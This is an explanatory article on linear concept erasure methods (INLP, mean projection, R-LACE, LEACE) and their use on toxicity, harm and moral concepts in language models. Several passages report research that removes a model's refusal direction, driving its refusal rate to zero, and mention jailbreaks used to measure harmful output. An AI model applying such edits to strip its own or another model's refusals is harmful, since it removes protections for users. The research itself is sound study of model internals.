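# Linear Erasure of Toxicity, Bias and Moral Concepts in Language Models

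## What does it mean to erase toxicity or morality from a language model?

Linear concept erasure edits the internal states of a language model so that no linear classifier can read a chosen concept from them. A linear classifier adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. The technique grew out of work on social bias, where the concept was typically gender, and researchers have since applied it to toxicity (roughly, rude or abusive language), harm and moral value. Erasing gender can be useful in itself, because a program that sorts biographies by profession is fairer if it cannot use gender. Making a chatbot unable to tell an insult from a compliment is useful only if it also stops the chatbot from insulting people, and whether it does is an empirical question.

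### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 medium, a small and much-studied OpenAI model, has 24 layers, and each of its hidden states has 1,024 numbers. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look at combinations of numbers.

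Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on hidden states to predict a label. Take two comments, "Thanks, that fixed it" and "You're an idiot and so is your brother". Run each through the model, average its hidden states, and the result is two points in a space of 1,024 dimensions. With many thousands of such points and a human label for each, one can ask whether a flat boundary separates the toxic comments from the rest. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with 561,808 comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had released. They held back a tenth of the comments, and the probe labelled 94% of those correctly. (Such a figure needs a baseline. If nine comments in ten are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" scores 90%.)

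The probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in the hidden state h, plus a constant b. It computes w · h + b, and a high total means "toxic". Geometrically, w is an arrow, and the probe measures how far along it a hidden state lies. This is what people mean when they say that toxicity "is a direction". Some concepts take several directions, which span a subspace. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took three collections of moral text and computed, for each, the difference between the average hidden states of moral and neutral passages. The three differences pointed in different directions, so the moral subspace in that work has three dimensions. Linear erasure edits the hidden states until no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness.

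A probe can detect something narrower than the concept it is named for. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced toxicity probes across 25 layers and attributed most of their confidence to a small set of early features that respond to derogatory words. In Lee and colleagues' work, the tokens closest to the probe direction were also obscenities. A "toxicity direction" may therefore mostly represent swearing, and the model may represent polite cruelty elsewhere. What a probe detects also depends on whose text it was trained on. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the hidden states came from the model's own replies, averaged over up to 64 generated tokens, and an automatic classifier supplied the labels. That probe tracks what the model is writing, which may differ from what it has just read.

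### Recognizing, producing and avoiding

Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between three abilities that need to be measured separately in language models. Recognizing obscenity and producing it are two of them, and each can occur without the other. A content moderator can recognize obscenity without producing any, and a parrot can swear without recognizing what it says as obscene.

Recognition is the ability to tell toxic, harmful or immoral content from other content. One way to measure it is probe accuracy, and another is to ask the model about a text. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) took text a model had generated, appended a question such as whether the text contained a threat, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The two measures can disagree, because a probe may find information in the hidden states that doesn't affect the model's answers.

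Production is the ability to write toxic text, and researchers measure it by scoring the text a model generates. Avoidance is the tendency not to write such text. Its standard measure in a chat model is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A low toxicity score alone doesn't show whether the model is unable to write toxic text or only tends not to.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated the production, refusal and detection of harmful content by deliberately damaging models. They measured production with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around refusal, and scored replies by how much usable harmful detail they contained. They measured refusal by keywords, and detection by accuracy on pairs of harmful and benign items. Zeroing a tiny set of weights that supported harmful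 replies cut production sharply but left refusal and detection largely in place. Damaging refusal left production intact. Similarly, when one brain injury removes speech but spares comprehension, and another does the reverse, neurologists infer that the two abilities probably don't depend on the same tissue. The results are good evidence of separate parts, though they concern individual weights rather than directions in hidden states.

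*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in one multilingual model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value at any layer. The model could therefore detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them.

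Avoidance also includes how a model acts, as well as what it refuses. A model may call an act wrong when asked, then choose that act in a scenario that rewards it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured judgment and action separately in OLMo-3, an open model with published training checkpoints, and found that the model's actions were worse than its judgments even before any safety training.

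### How toxic is a text?

Researchers need to score hundreds of thousands of texts to count toxic output. Most in this field have used Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

The best-known benchmark built on it comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective scores them all. Two numbers come out:

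- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

The small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, and it wrote something toxic at least once for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. The far larger GPT-3 scored almost the same. Both measures depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they run well above the average score. An edit that makes a model more repetitive can lower the maximum without making the typical continuation less toxic. Gibberish also scores low, so Lee and colleagues reported perplexity as well, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

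Perspective also has problems. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own reading of 100 texts by GPT-2 and found 80% pairwise agreement, compared with 88% for human-written documents. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It reports that, among other faults, Perspective overrates the toxicity of text that is in African-American English or merely names a minority, and misses hatred that uses no hateful words. An edit that made a model mention gay people less often could therefore appear to reduce toxicity. Jigsaw also retrained the scoring model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Scores from before and after an edit are comparable only if they come from the same version of the scorer,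 and scores from papers years apart are hardly comparable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rerun the old measurements.

An experiment is also somewhat circular when it takes the probe's labels from Jigsaw's comments and grades the output with Jigsaw's service, because both steps rely on one organisation's idea of toxicity.

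### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the opening of an abusive forum post, it tends to continue abusively, because that is how such posts continue. It has little tendency to refuse, so whether it avoids toxic words depends on how probable they are. Developers then train it on instructions and on human preferences between replies to make it helpful and harmless. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained models on toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.84 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for the instruction-trained version. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.86 and 0.66.

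The later training seems to change what a model avoids far more than what it recognizes. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through 25 checkpoints, and a linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at every one, including those from before any safety training. But the direction that controls refusal in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Deleting the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100% and the moral judgment score changed by two points.

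Lee and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 medium. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones, and its average toxicity on very provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to bypass them.

An erasure result on a base model is weak evidence about a chat model. Editing a base model changes how likely it is to produce toxic words, but the same edit to a chat model may or may not also affect a refusal mechanism that the base model lacks.

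### Why erase a concept at all?

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the main erasure methods, gives two reasons to erase a concept. The first is fairness: a classifier should not base its decisions on gender or race, and it cannot do so if its inputs no longer carry that information. The second is interpretability, where the edit serves as an experiment. A third motive is to make generated text less toxic, but the case for erasure is weaker here. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, prefer steering, which moves hidden states toward the non-toxic side, because a model that cannot tell toxic from non-toxic text might even write more toxic text.

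The logic of erasure is clearest when it is used as an experiment. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argued that if a model uses a property for a task, then removing the property should hurt the task. They tested this on BERT, a Google model that predicts words from context. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases in BERT's hidden states with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. Yet after they removed that information, BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy, the same as before. The information was present but this part of the model did not use it, so high probe accuracy does not show that a model relies on a concept. In contrast, removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) reduced BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%.

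Any edit can damage a model, so the test needs controls. Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In the part-of-speech case, this lowered performance by only about four points. They also gave the edited model the true labels and retrained its final stage. If performance recovers, the missing concept is enough to explain the loss.

Erasing a concept shows whether a model relies on it only if the method removes little else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical relations from BERT in several ways. INLP, an older iterative method, removed 779 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the INLP result doesn't show that BERT relies on grammar. Mean projection removed only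 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions did no visible harm, which shows that BERT does rely on grammar.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that an edit should be complete, leaving nothing of the target concept, and selective, leaving everything else unchanged. In their tests on BERT, methods that remove a concept did far worse on the two criteria combined than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. They did not test LEACE, so newer removal methods may do better than these results suggest.

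When the target is morality, it is also hard to know what an edit has removed. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, disabled the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that most affected moral answers. On 400 short scenarios, this removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%. That would usually count as a success, but the same heads mattered just as much for judgments by non-moral norms, so the edit had disabled evaluation in general.

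### Three possible results

Erasing toxicity or harm from a model can weaken its measured avoidance, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

If avoidance weakens after erasure, and the model writes more abuse or refuses fewer harmful requests, this suggests that avoiding harm depended on recognizing it. The random control matters most here because refusal can depend on a single direction, and an imprecise edit may disrupt refusal directly without affecting recognition.

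Reduced toxicity after erasure suggests that the model was using the erased direction to produce toxic text and did not need the distinction to avoid producing it. But general damage to the model can also reduce toxicity. After Orgad and colleagues removed weights tied to harmfulness, models began refusing even when asked to explain or detect harm, as if refusal were their default. Much of the apparently lost ability returned when the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer.

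The hardest result to interpret is no change in the model's behavior after erasure. Avoidance may never have depended on the concept, the concept may have survived in a form that linear probes cannot read, or later layers may have recomputed it from the surrounding text. The edit may also have removed the wrong part of a broad concept. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, refusal responds to one narrow harm direction, while moral judgment draws on much more of the moral subspace. Experimenters who erased "morality" and those who erased "harm" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

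## How do INLP, mean projection and LEACE remove a concept?

Both the method and the labels affect what an edit removes. INLP, mean projection and LEACE each use a set of labeled hidden states to compute a fixed formula, which researchers can apply to any hidden state without knowing its label. The formulas remove different directions and do different amounts of damage.

The differences between the three methods can be calculated exactly in a toy model with two numbers per hidden state. Each state is x = (c + t, t). The concept c is +1 for toxic text and −1 for harmless text, with equal probability. The content t is everything else in the state, and it is independent of c, with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the second number from the first gives c, so a linear classifier can read the concept perfectly. A good edit prevents linear classifiers from reading c and keeps t.

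### INLP

INLP is the oldest of the three methods. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. With two classes, its weights form one vector, w.
2. Subtract from every state its component along w, which gives x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The total w·x is now 0 for every state, so the classifier is useless. (The vectors with w·x = 0 make up the nullspace of w, hence "iterative nullspace projection".)
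3. Train a fresh classifier on the edited states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a fresh classifier does no better than the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label.

Every new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds on a two-class concept remove n dimensions.

The first test used GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. The researchers labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased according to where they fell between "he" and "she", and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, which fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%, so the hand-picked directions evidently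 didn't capture all the gender information in the vectors.

In the toy model, INLP's first round fails to remove the concept. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because the difference between the two numbers is c. Removing that direction turns (c + t, t) into (t + c/2, t + c/2). The old classifier now fails, but both numbers are still higher on average for toxic text. If t follows a bell curve, a new classifier can check whether either number is positive and be right 69% of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), erasing all the content along with the concept.

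This happens because a classifier's weights both detect the concept and cancel out other content. Here, the weight of 1 detects the concept, and the weight of −1 on the second number subtracts content that would otherwise obscure it. The second number contains nothing about the concept, but INLP removes the whole direction of the weight vector, including the part that only cancels content.

Every method here is also limited because guardedness is a property of a whole dataset and may not hold within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across a collection of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. In their biography experiments, they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession to reduce this problem. Toxicity could also remain readable within comments on a single subject.

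### Mean projection

Mean projection is simpler. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) take the difference between the average states of the two classes, scale it to length 1, and remove that single direction. In the toy model, the average toxic state is (1, 0) and the average harmless state is (−1, 0). These differ only in the first number, so mean projection removes the concept in one step by setting that number to zero. The result is (0, t), which keeps the content in the second number.

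On the GloVe words, one mean projection lowered the accuracy of gender prediction to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that accuracy. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors much less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while the full run of INLP changed 43.

The later rounds of INLP behaved much like random deletions. After 35 rounds, distances between the word vectors agreed better with human judgments of similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. To test whether the later rounds had helped by removing subtle gender information that mean projection missed, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections in random directions. The correlation averaged 0.478, and random projections alone gave 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions.

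The researchers trace INLP's inefficiency partly to its choice of classifier. They assume a support vector machine, which places its boundary according to the points nearest to it and largely ignores the rest. An average uses every point, but a few extreme states can pull it away from where most of its class lies. They also propose a version that uses a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes too much computation to find exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

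### R-LACE

R-LACE treats erasure as a game between two players. One trains a linear classifier to predict the concept as well as possible, while the other deletes a fixed number of directions, chosen to make that prediction as bad as possible. Each step of INLP deletes directions based only on the classifier just trained, whereas R-LACE's deletion has to work against every linear classifier. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found the game hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, which hampers gradual search. They therefore widened the search to include such averages and improved the two players in turn.

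For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between state and label. INLP starts by removing the direction of the regression weights, which is usually different. In the toy model, the covariance direction is (1, 0) and the regression weights point along (1, −1), so the exact solution is the same as mean projection, which also removes (1, 0).

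For classification there is no such formula, but removing one direction was enough in every experiment the researchers ran. In one, a classifier could predict gender from BERT's hidden states for short biographies with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one R-LACE direction lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the majority rate, while one round of INLP lowered it only to 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 rounds, which also reduced accuracy at predicting professions from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after R-LACE.

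*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same contrast for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. It measures the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting one R-LACE direction brought the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models tested, but after 32 rounds of INLP it was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

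### Why equal averages are enough

Mean projection worked in practice before anyone had a full account of why. *LEACE* supplied one by proving that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess (linear guardedness).
- Every class has the same average hidden state.
- Every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label.

"Better" here means a lower loss, the penalty that training minimizes. The theorem covers convex losses, for which the penalty on the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual choices, are convex.

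Suppose that the toxic and harmless classes have the same average state. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on the toxic states is at least the loss it would have if it gave all of them its average prediction. Because the classifier is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the average state. The same holds for the harmless states, which have the same average state. So the classifier can do no better than giving every text that same prediction.

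Now suppose the averages differ. If we start from the best constant guess and tilt the weights slightly toward the difference between the averages, scores rise on average for toxic text and fall for harmless text. With cross-entropy, a small enough tilt lowers the loss. So if no linear classifier beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

The covariance between a state and the label for class j is the probability of class j times the difference between that class's average state and the overall average. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

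An edit of the form Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, achieves linear guardedness if and only if P maps the covariance vector to zero. For two classes, this vector is parallel to the difference between the class means. Mean projection therefore meets this condition, while a single round of INLP usually does not.

The guarantee covers a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose each state is a single number. Nine in ten toxic texts have the value −1 and the rest have 9, while nine in ten harmless texts have the value 1 and the rest have −9. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the texts correctly. Ordinary training would not find that threshold, because it minimizes loss and no weights achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But when there are outliers like these, a linear classifier tuned for accuracy can still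 detect the concept.

### LEACE

Many edits satisfy the theorem. Replacing every hidden state with zeros does, for instance. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. For a concept with two classes, the formula is:

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

Here μ is the average state, and σ = Cov(X, Z) is the vector of covariances between each number in the state X and the label Z. Σ is the matrix of covariances among those numbers.

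In the LEACE formula, Σ⁻¹σ is the weight vector of the best least-squares classifier, so the fraction measures the concept in the state x using that classifier. LEACE then subtracts that amount along σ, the direction in which the class averages differ. INLP uses the classifier's direction for both measuring and subtracting, while mean projection uses the difference between the class averages for both.

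In the toy model, the first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The covariance vector σ is (1, 0), because only the first number contains c. Then Σ⁻¹σ = (1, −1), so the classifier's reading is (c + t) − t = c. The denominator is 1, so LEACE subtracts c from the first number and returns (t, t).

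| Method | Measures the concept along | Subtracts along | Edited state | Mean squared change | Linear guardedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (t + c/2, t + c/2) | 0.5 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | both dimensions | both dimensions | (0, 0) | 3 | yes |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, t) | 2 | yes |
| LEACE | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (t, t) | 1 | yes |

Mean projection and LEACE both remove the concept and preserve t, but they leave different values in the first position. A later part of the model that uses c + t from that position gets 0 after mean projection and t after LEACE, which is much closer to the original value. LEACE can restore t there because it can be recovered from the second number. *LEACE* uses the same example, with the two coordinates swapped, to show that perpendicular projections don't always change the states least, contrary to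 a common assumption. Earlier researchers had used them because they move a point the shortest distance to a given subspace. But guardedness determines only which direction must be removed, not the subspace where the states end up, so a slanted projection can move them to a nearer subspace.

LEACE is usually coded as a sequence of steps. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), for example, subtracts the average and then applies a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It removes the concept direction with an ordinary perpendicular projection, then undoes the whitening and adds the average back. This works because, in whitened states, the classifier's weights and the difference between the class averages point the same way. A single INLP round with a least-squares classifier would have the same effect on whitened states.

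LEACE's advantage over mean projection also appears in real models. In the grammar experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE deleted as many directions as mean projection and left a probe with the same 14% accuracy. But BERT still predicted words with 87% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 79% after mean projection. LEACE also did less damage on two kinds of part-of-speech label, by 3 and 6 points. The researchers still recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation.

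The remaining 14% is a little above the majority rate of 11%, which both methods should reach in theory. One possible reason is sampling error, since the theorem assumes exact averages and in practice people estimate them from a limited number of texts. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, measured how much this matters on artificial states of 1,024 numbers, as wide as those of GPT-2 medium. Only the first number determined the label. When they estimated the class averages from 100 examples and applied mean projection, a new classifier still reached an AUC of 0.881 on fresh data. With 8,000 examples, it reached 0.572. Erasing toxicity with a few hundred labelled comments will therefore probably leave a good deal of it, so it is worth testing the result on comments not used for fitting.

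### Directional ablation

Many experiments on refusal and harm use a simpler edit called directional ablation. Researchers choose a direction v of length 1 and replace each hidden state x with x − v(v·x) while the model runs. Whether this removes the concept depends on how they choose v. If v is the normalized difference between class averages, ablation is the same as mean projection and guards the concept against linear probes. If v is the normalized weight vector of a probe, ablation is one round of INLP, and another linear probe will usually find the concept again.

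Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that ablating the difference between averages is a special case of LEACE. The condition is that the hidden states have mean zero and identity covariance, meaning that every direction has variance 1 and no two numbers are correlated. The formula shows why. With μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, it shrinks to x − σ(σ·x)/(σ·σ), which is x − v(v·x) with v equal to σ scaled to length 1. (Something weaker is enough. The average state must have no component along v, and v must be uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to it.)

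Hidden states generally vary more in some directions than in others. In one set of states from V-JEPA2, a video model, Jin and colleagues found about 90,000 times as much variance in the widest direction as in the narrowest. In such a space, ablation discards content that LEACE would have restored from correlated numbers elsewhere in the hidden state.

Ablation also sets the average component along v to zero, whereas LEACE leaves it unchanged. If hidden states normally have a component of about 5 along v, ablation shifts all of them by about 5, whether they come from toxic or harmless text. This constant shift doesn't affect whether a linear probe can detect the concept, but it may well affect later layers. When a model behaves differently after ablation, part of the change may come from this shift.

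### Why INLP rounds don't count dimensions

INLP may take 35 rounds to remove a concept that occupies fewer than 35 dimensions. *Null It Out* treated the number of rounds as the number of dimensions and described gender as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions. R-LACE cast doubt on that when it removed gender from the same GloVe vectors by erasing only one direction.

Jin and colleagues proved that the number of rounds INLP takes does not measure a concept's dimension. They considered states of the form (S + aN, N), where S and N are independent and follow bell curves, the label is the sign of S, and a sets how much of N is added to the first number. Changing a does not change the information in the state, because subtracting a times the second number from the first always recovers S. Deleting one direction is always enough to remove the concept. But their version of INLP, which stops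 only when no linear signal remains, takes one round when a = 0 and two rounds for any other value. The toy model in this section is the case a = 1 with a two-valued concept, which is why INLP needed two rounds and destroyed everything.

The gap can be much larger than one round. The researchers took states of eight numbers, with a concept that needs two directions, and remixed the coordinates in 50 ways at each of four strengths. Erasing one direction at a time took two rounds before the remixing and always took eight after it, which erased all eight dimensions. Rotating the coordinates made no difference, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. When the researchers measured lengths and angles relative to the covariance of the states, as LEACE in effect does, erasure always took two rounds, even after the remixing.

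An exact stopping rule exaggerates the problem a little, because slight mixing leaves a trace too small to detect in practice. But in a simulation with 4,000 examples and a realistic stopping rule, the unmixed states took one round in all 20 runs, while the states with a = 1 took three to eight rounds, with eight the maximum allowed.

A high number of INLP rounds is better evidence of how much else the edit has removed than of how complex the model's representation of toxicity is. If INLP erases toxicity from one model in 10 rounds and from another in 40, the second model's hidden states may just have more correlated coordinates.

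### Erasing at every layer

Later layers may recompute a concept after an edit removes it. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, guards against this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn. It fits and applies LEACE at the first layer, then fits the next layer's edit to the resulting states, and so on through the last layer. The edits are fitted in sequence because each one changes the states that reach later layers, so edits fitted to the original model's states may fail to remove the concept.

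INLP removes too much to show reliably where a model uses a concept. In a test that erased part of speech (18 labels) from one BERT layer at a time, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common label. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more believable because LEACE removed far fewer dimensions.

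A slanted projection can make a state longer, as in the toy model, where LEACE moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). When scrubbing first used LEACE, this growth sometimes ran out of control over many layers and made the model's output meaningless. The remedy was to blend LEACE with a perpendicular projection whenever an edit would increase the overall variance of the states. Any such blend still guards the concept, because both matrices reduce the covariance with the label to zero.

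The main experiment scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. A tagging program labeled about four million tokens for fitting the edits and as many for testing. The researchers compared the results with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which deletes the covariance directions with a perpendicular projection. SAL is identical to mean projection when there are two classes, so it serves as the version of mean projection for many classes. The scores below are perplexities in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

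| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing an equal number of random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend heavily on part of speech. LEACE and SAL both make part of speech linearly unreadable, but SAL raised perplexity far more in every model. The excess must come from damage to other information, so a researcher who used only SAL would overestimate how much the models rely on part of speech.

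The LEACE figures may be too high as well. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than the predictor that ignores context. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model do worse than that, so the edits probably also pushed hidden states into regions that later layers could not handle. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with measurements of how the model's behaviour changes. Toxicity is a candidate, since erasing a concept with two classes removes only one direction per layer.

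## Does linear erasure remove the concept or only one readout of it?

Linear erasure has no effect on some concepts. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 if a comment's wording is insulting and −1 if it is flattering. The second, x₂, is +1 if the writer is sincere and −1 if the writer is being ironic. Each number is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the two are independent. Sincere insults and ironic flattery ("another brilliant idea, genius") are toxic, while sincere praise and ironic insults between friends are harmless. A comment is therefore toxic exactly when x₁x₂ = +1.

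The toxic states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the states satisfy linear guardedness without any editing. LEACE subtracts nothing, and mean projection has no direction to remove. The guarantee covers a classifier's loss, not its accuracy, so a straight line that cuts off one corner still classifies three of the four states correctly. Multiplying the two numbers classifies all four correctly, because the product is 1 for toxic states and −1 for harmless ones.

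A language model could do something equivalent in a single layer. The absolute value of x₁ + x₂ is 2 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones, and two simple units can compute it. One outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −(x₁ + x₂). Once the layer adds the sum of these two outputs to the hidden state, a linear probe can read toxicity from it. Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of similar units.

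### What nonlinear probes recover

Real hidden states also keep a lot of nonlinear information after linear erasure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three standard datasets and then trained small neural networks to recover the erased concept. One dataset, Bias in Bios, has about 400,000 short web biographies, each labeled with a gender and a profession. A network could predict gender from BERT's hidden states with 99.4% accuracy before the edit and 98.6% after it. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. On GloVe word vectors, accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell only from 100% to 96.3%. On tweets in African-American or Standard American English, accuracy at telling the dialects apart fell from 88.0% to 84.5%.

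One likely reason is the subset problem described for INLP. Men's and women's biographies can have the same average representation overall but different averages among nurses, with the opposite difference among surgeons. A network can detect the profession and apply a different boundary to each one, whereas a linear classifier has to use the same boundary for all of them. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) plotted what a nonlinear probe extracts after several earlier kinds of erasure, and men and women still formed distinguishable groups within each profession. Toxicity could survive in the same way if abuse about football and abuse about immigration differ from harmless text in different directions.

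LEACE made gender somewhat harder to extract. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured minimum description length, which rises with the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. On the biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while the strongest erasers raised it to about 190 or more.

A nonlinear probe, like a linear one, can find information that the model ignores, so finding a concept after erasure doesn't show that the model still uses it. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks usually encode features in linear subspaces and suggests that nonlinear erasure may therefore be unnecessary. That could be right for many concepts, but the layers that receive an edited state are nonlinear and might be able to use information that a linear probe can't find.

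The end of the model is a partial exception because it computes each token's raw score linearly, by multiplying the final hidden state by a matrix. If an edit equalises the class averages of that hidden state, every token has the same average raw score after toxic text as after harmless text. But the model then turns raw scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, so a swear word's average probability can still be higher after toxic text if its raw score varies more widely there.

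### Erasers that target nonlinear probes

To defeat every probe, including nonlinear ones, an edit has to make the whole distribution of states the same for both classes, including its spread and shape. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, density matching, tries to do this with a linear projection. It searches for a chosen number of dimensions whose removal makes the two classes most alike. The method works much better after LEACE, because the search has trouble with strong linear signals. With 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions kept, a network could predict gender with 88.2% accuracy after density matching alone and 59.7% after LEACE followed by density matching.

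Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each network rewrites the states to lower their statistical dependence on the concept, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. The networks are also trained to preserve information about the original states and, if the researchers supply labels, about a task such as predicting professions. Some earlier nonlinear erasers mapped the states into a larger space and erased the concept linearly there, so a probe that was nonlinear in that space could still recover it. On BERT's states, after the best earlier method, probes could still predict gender or dialect with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and set-up. After Obliviator, their accuracy was close to chance in every case.

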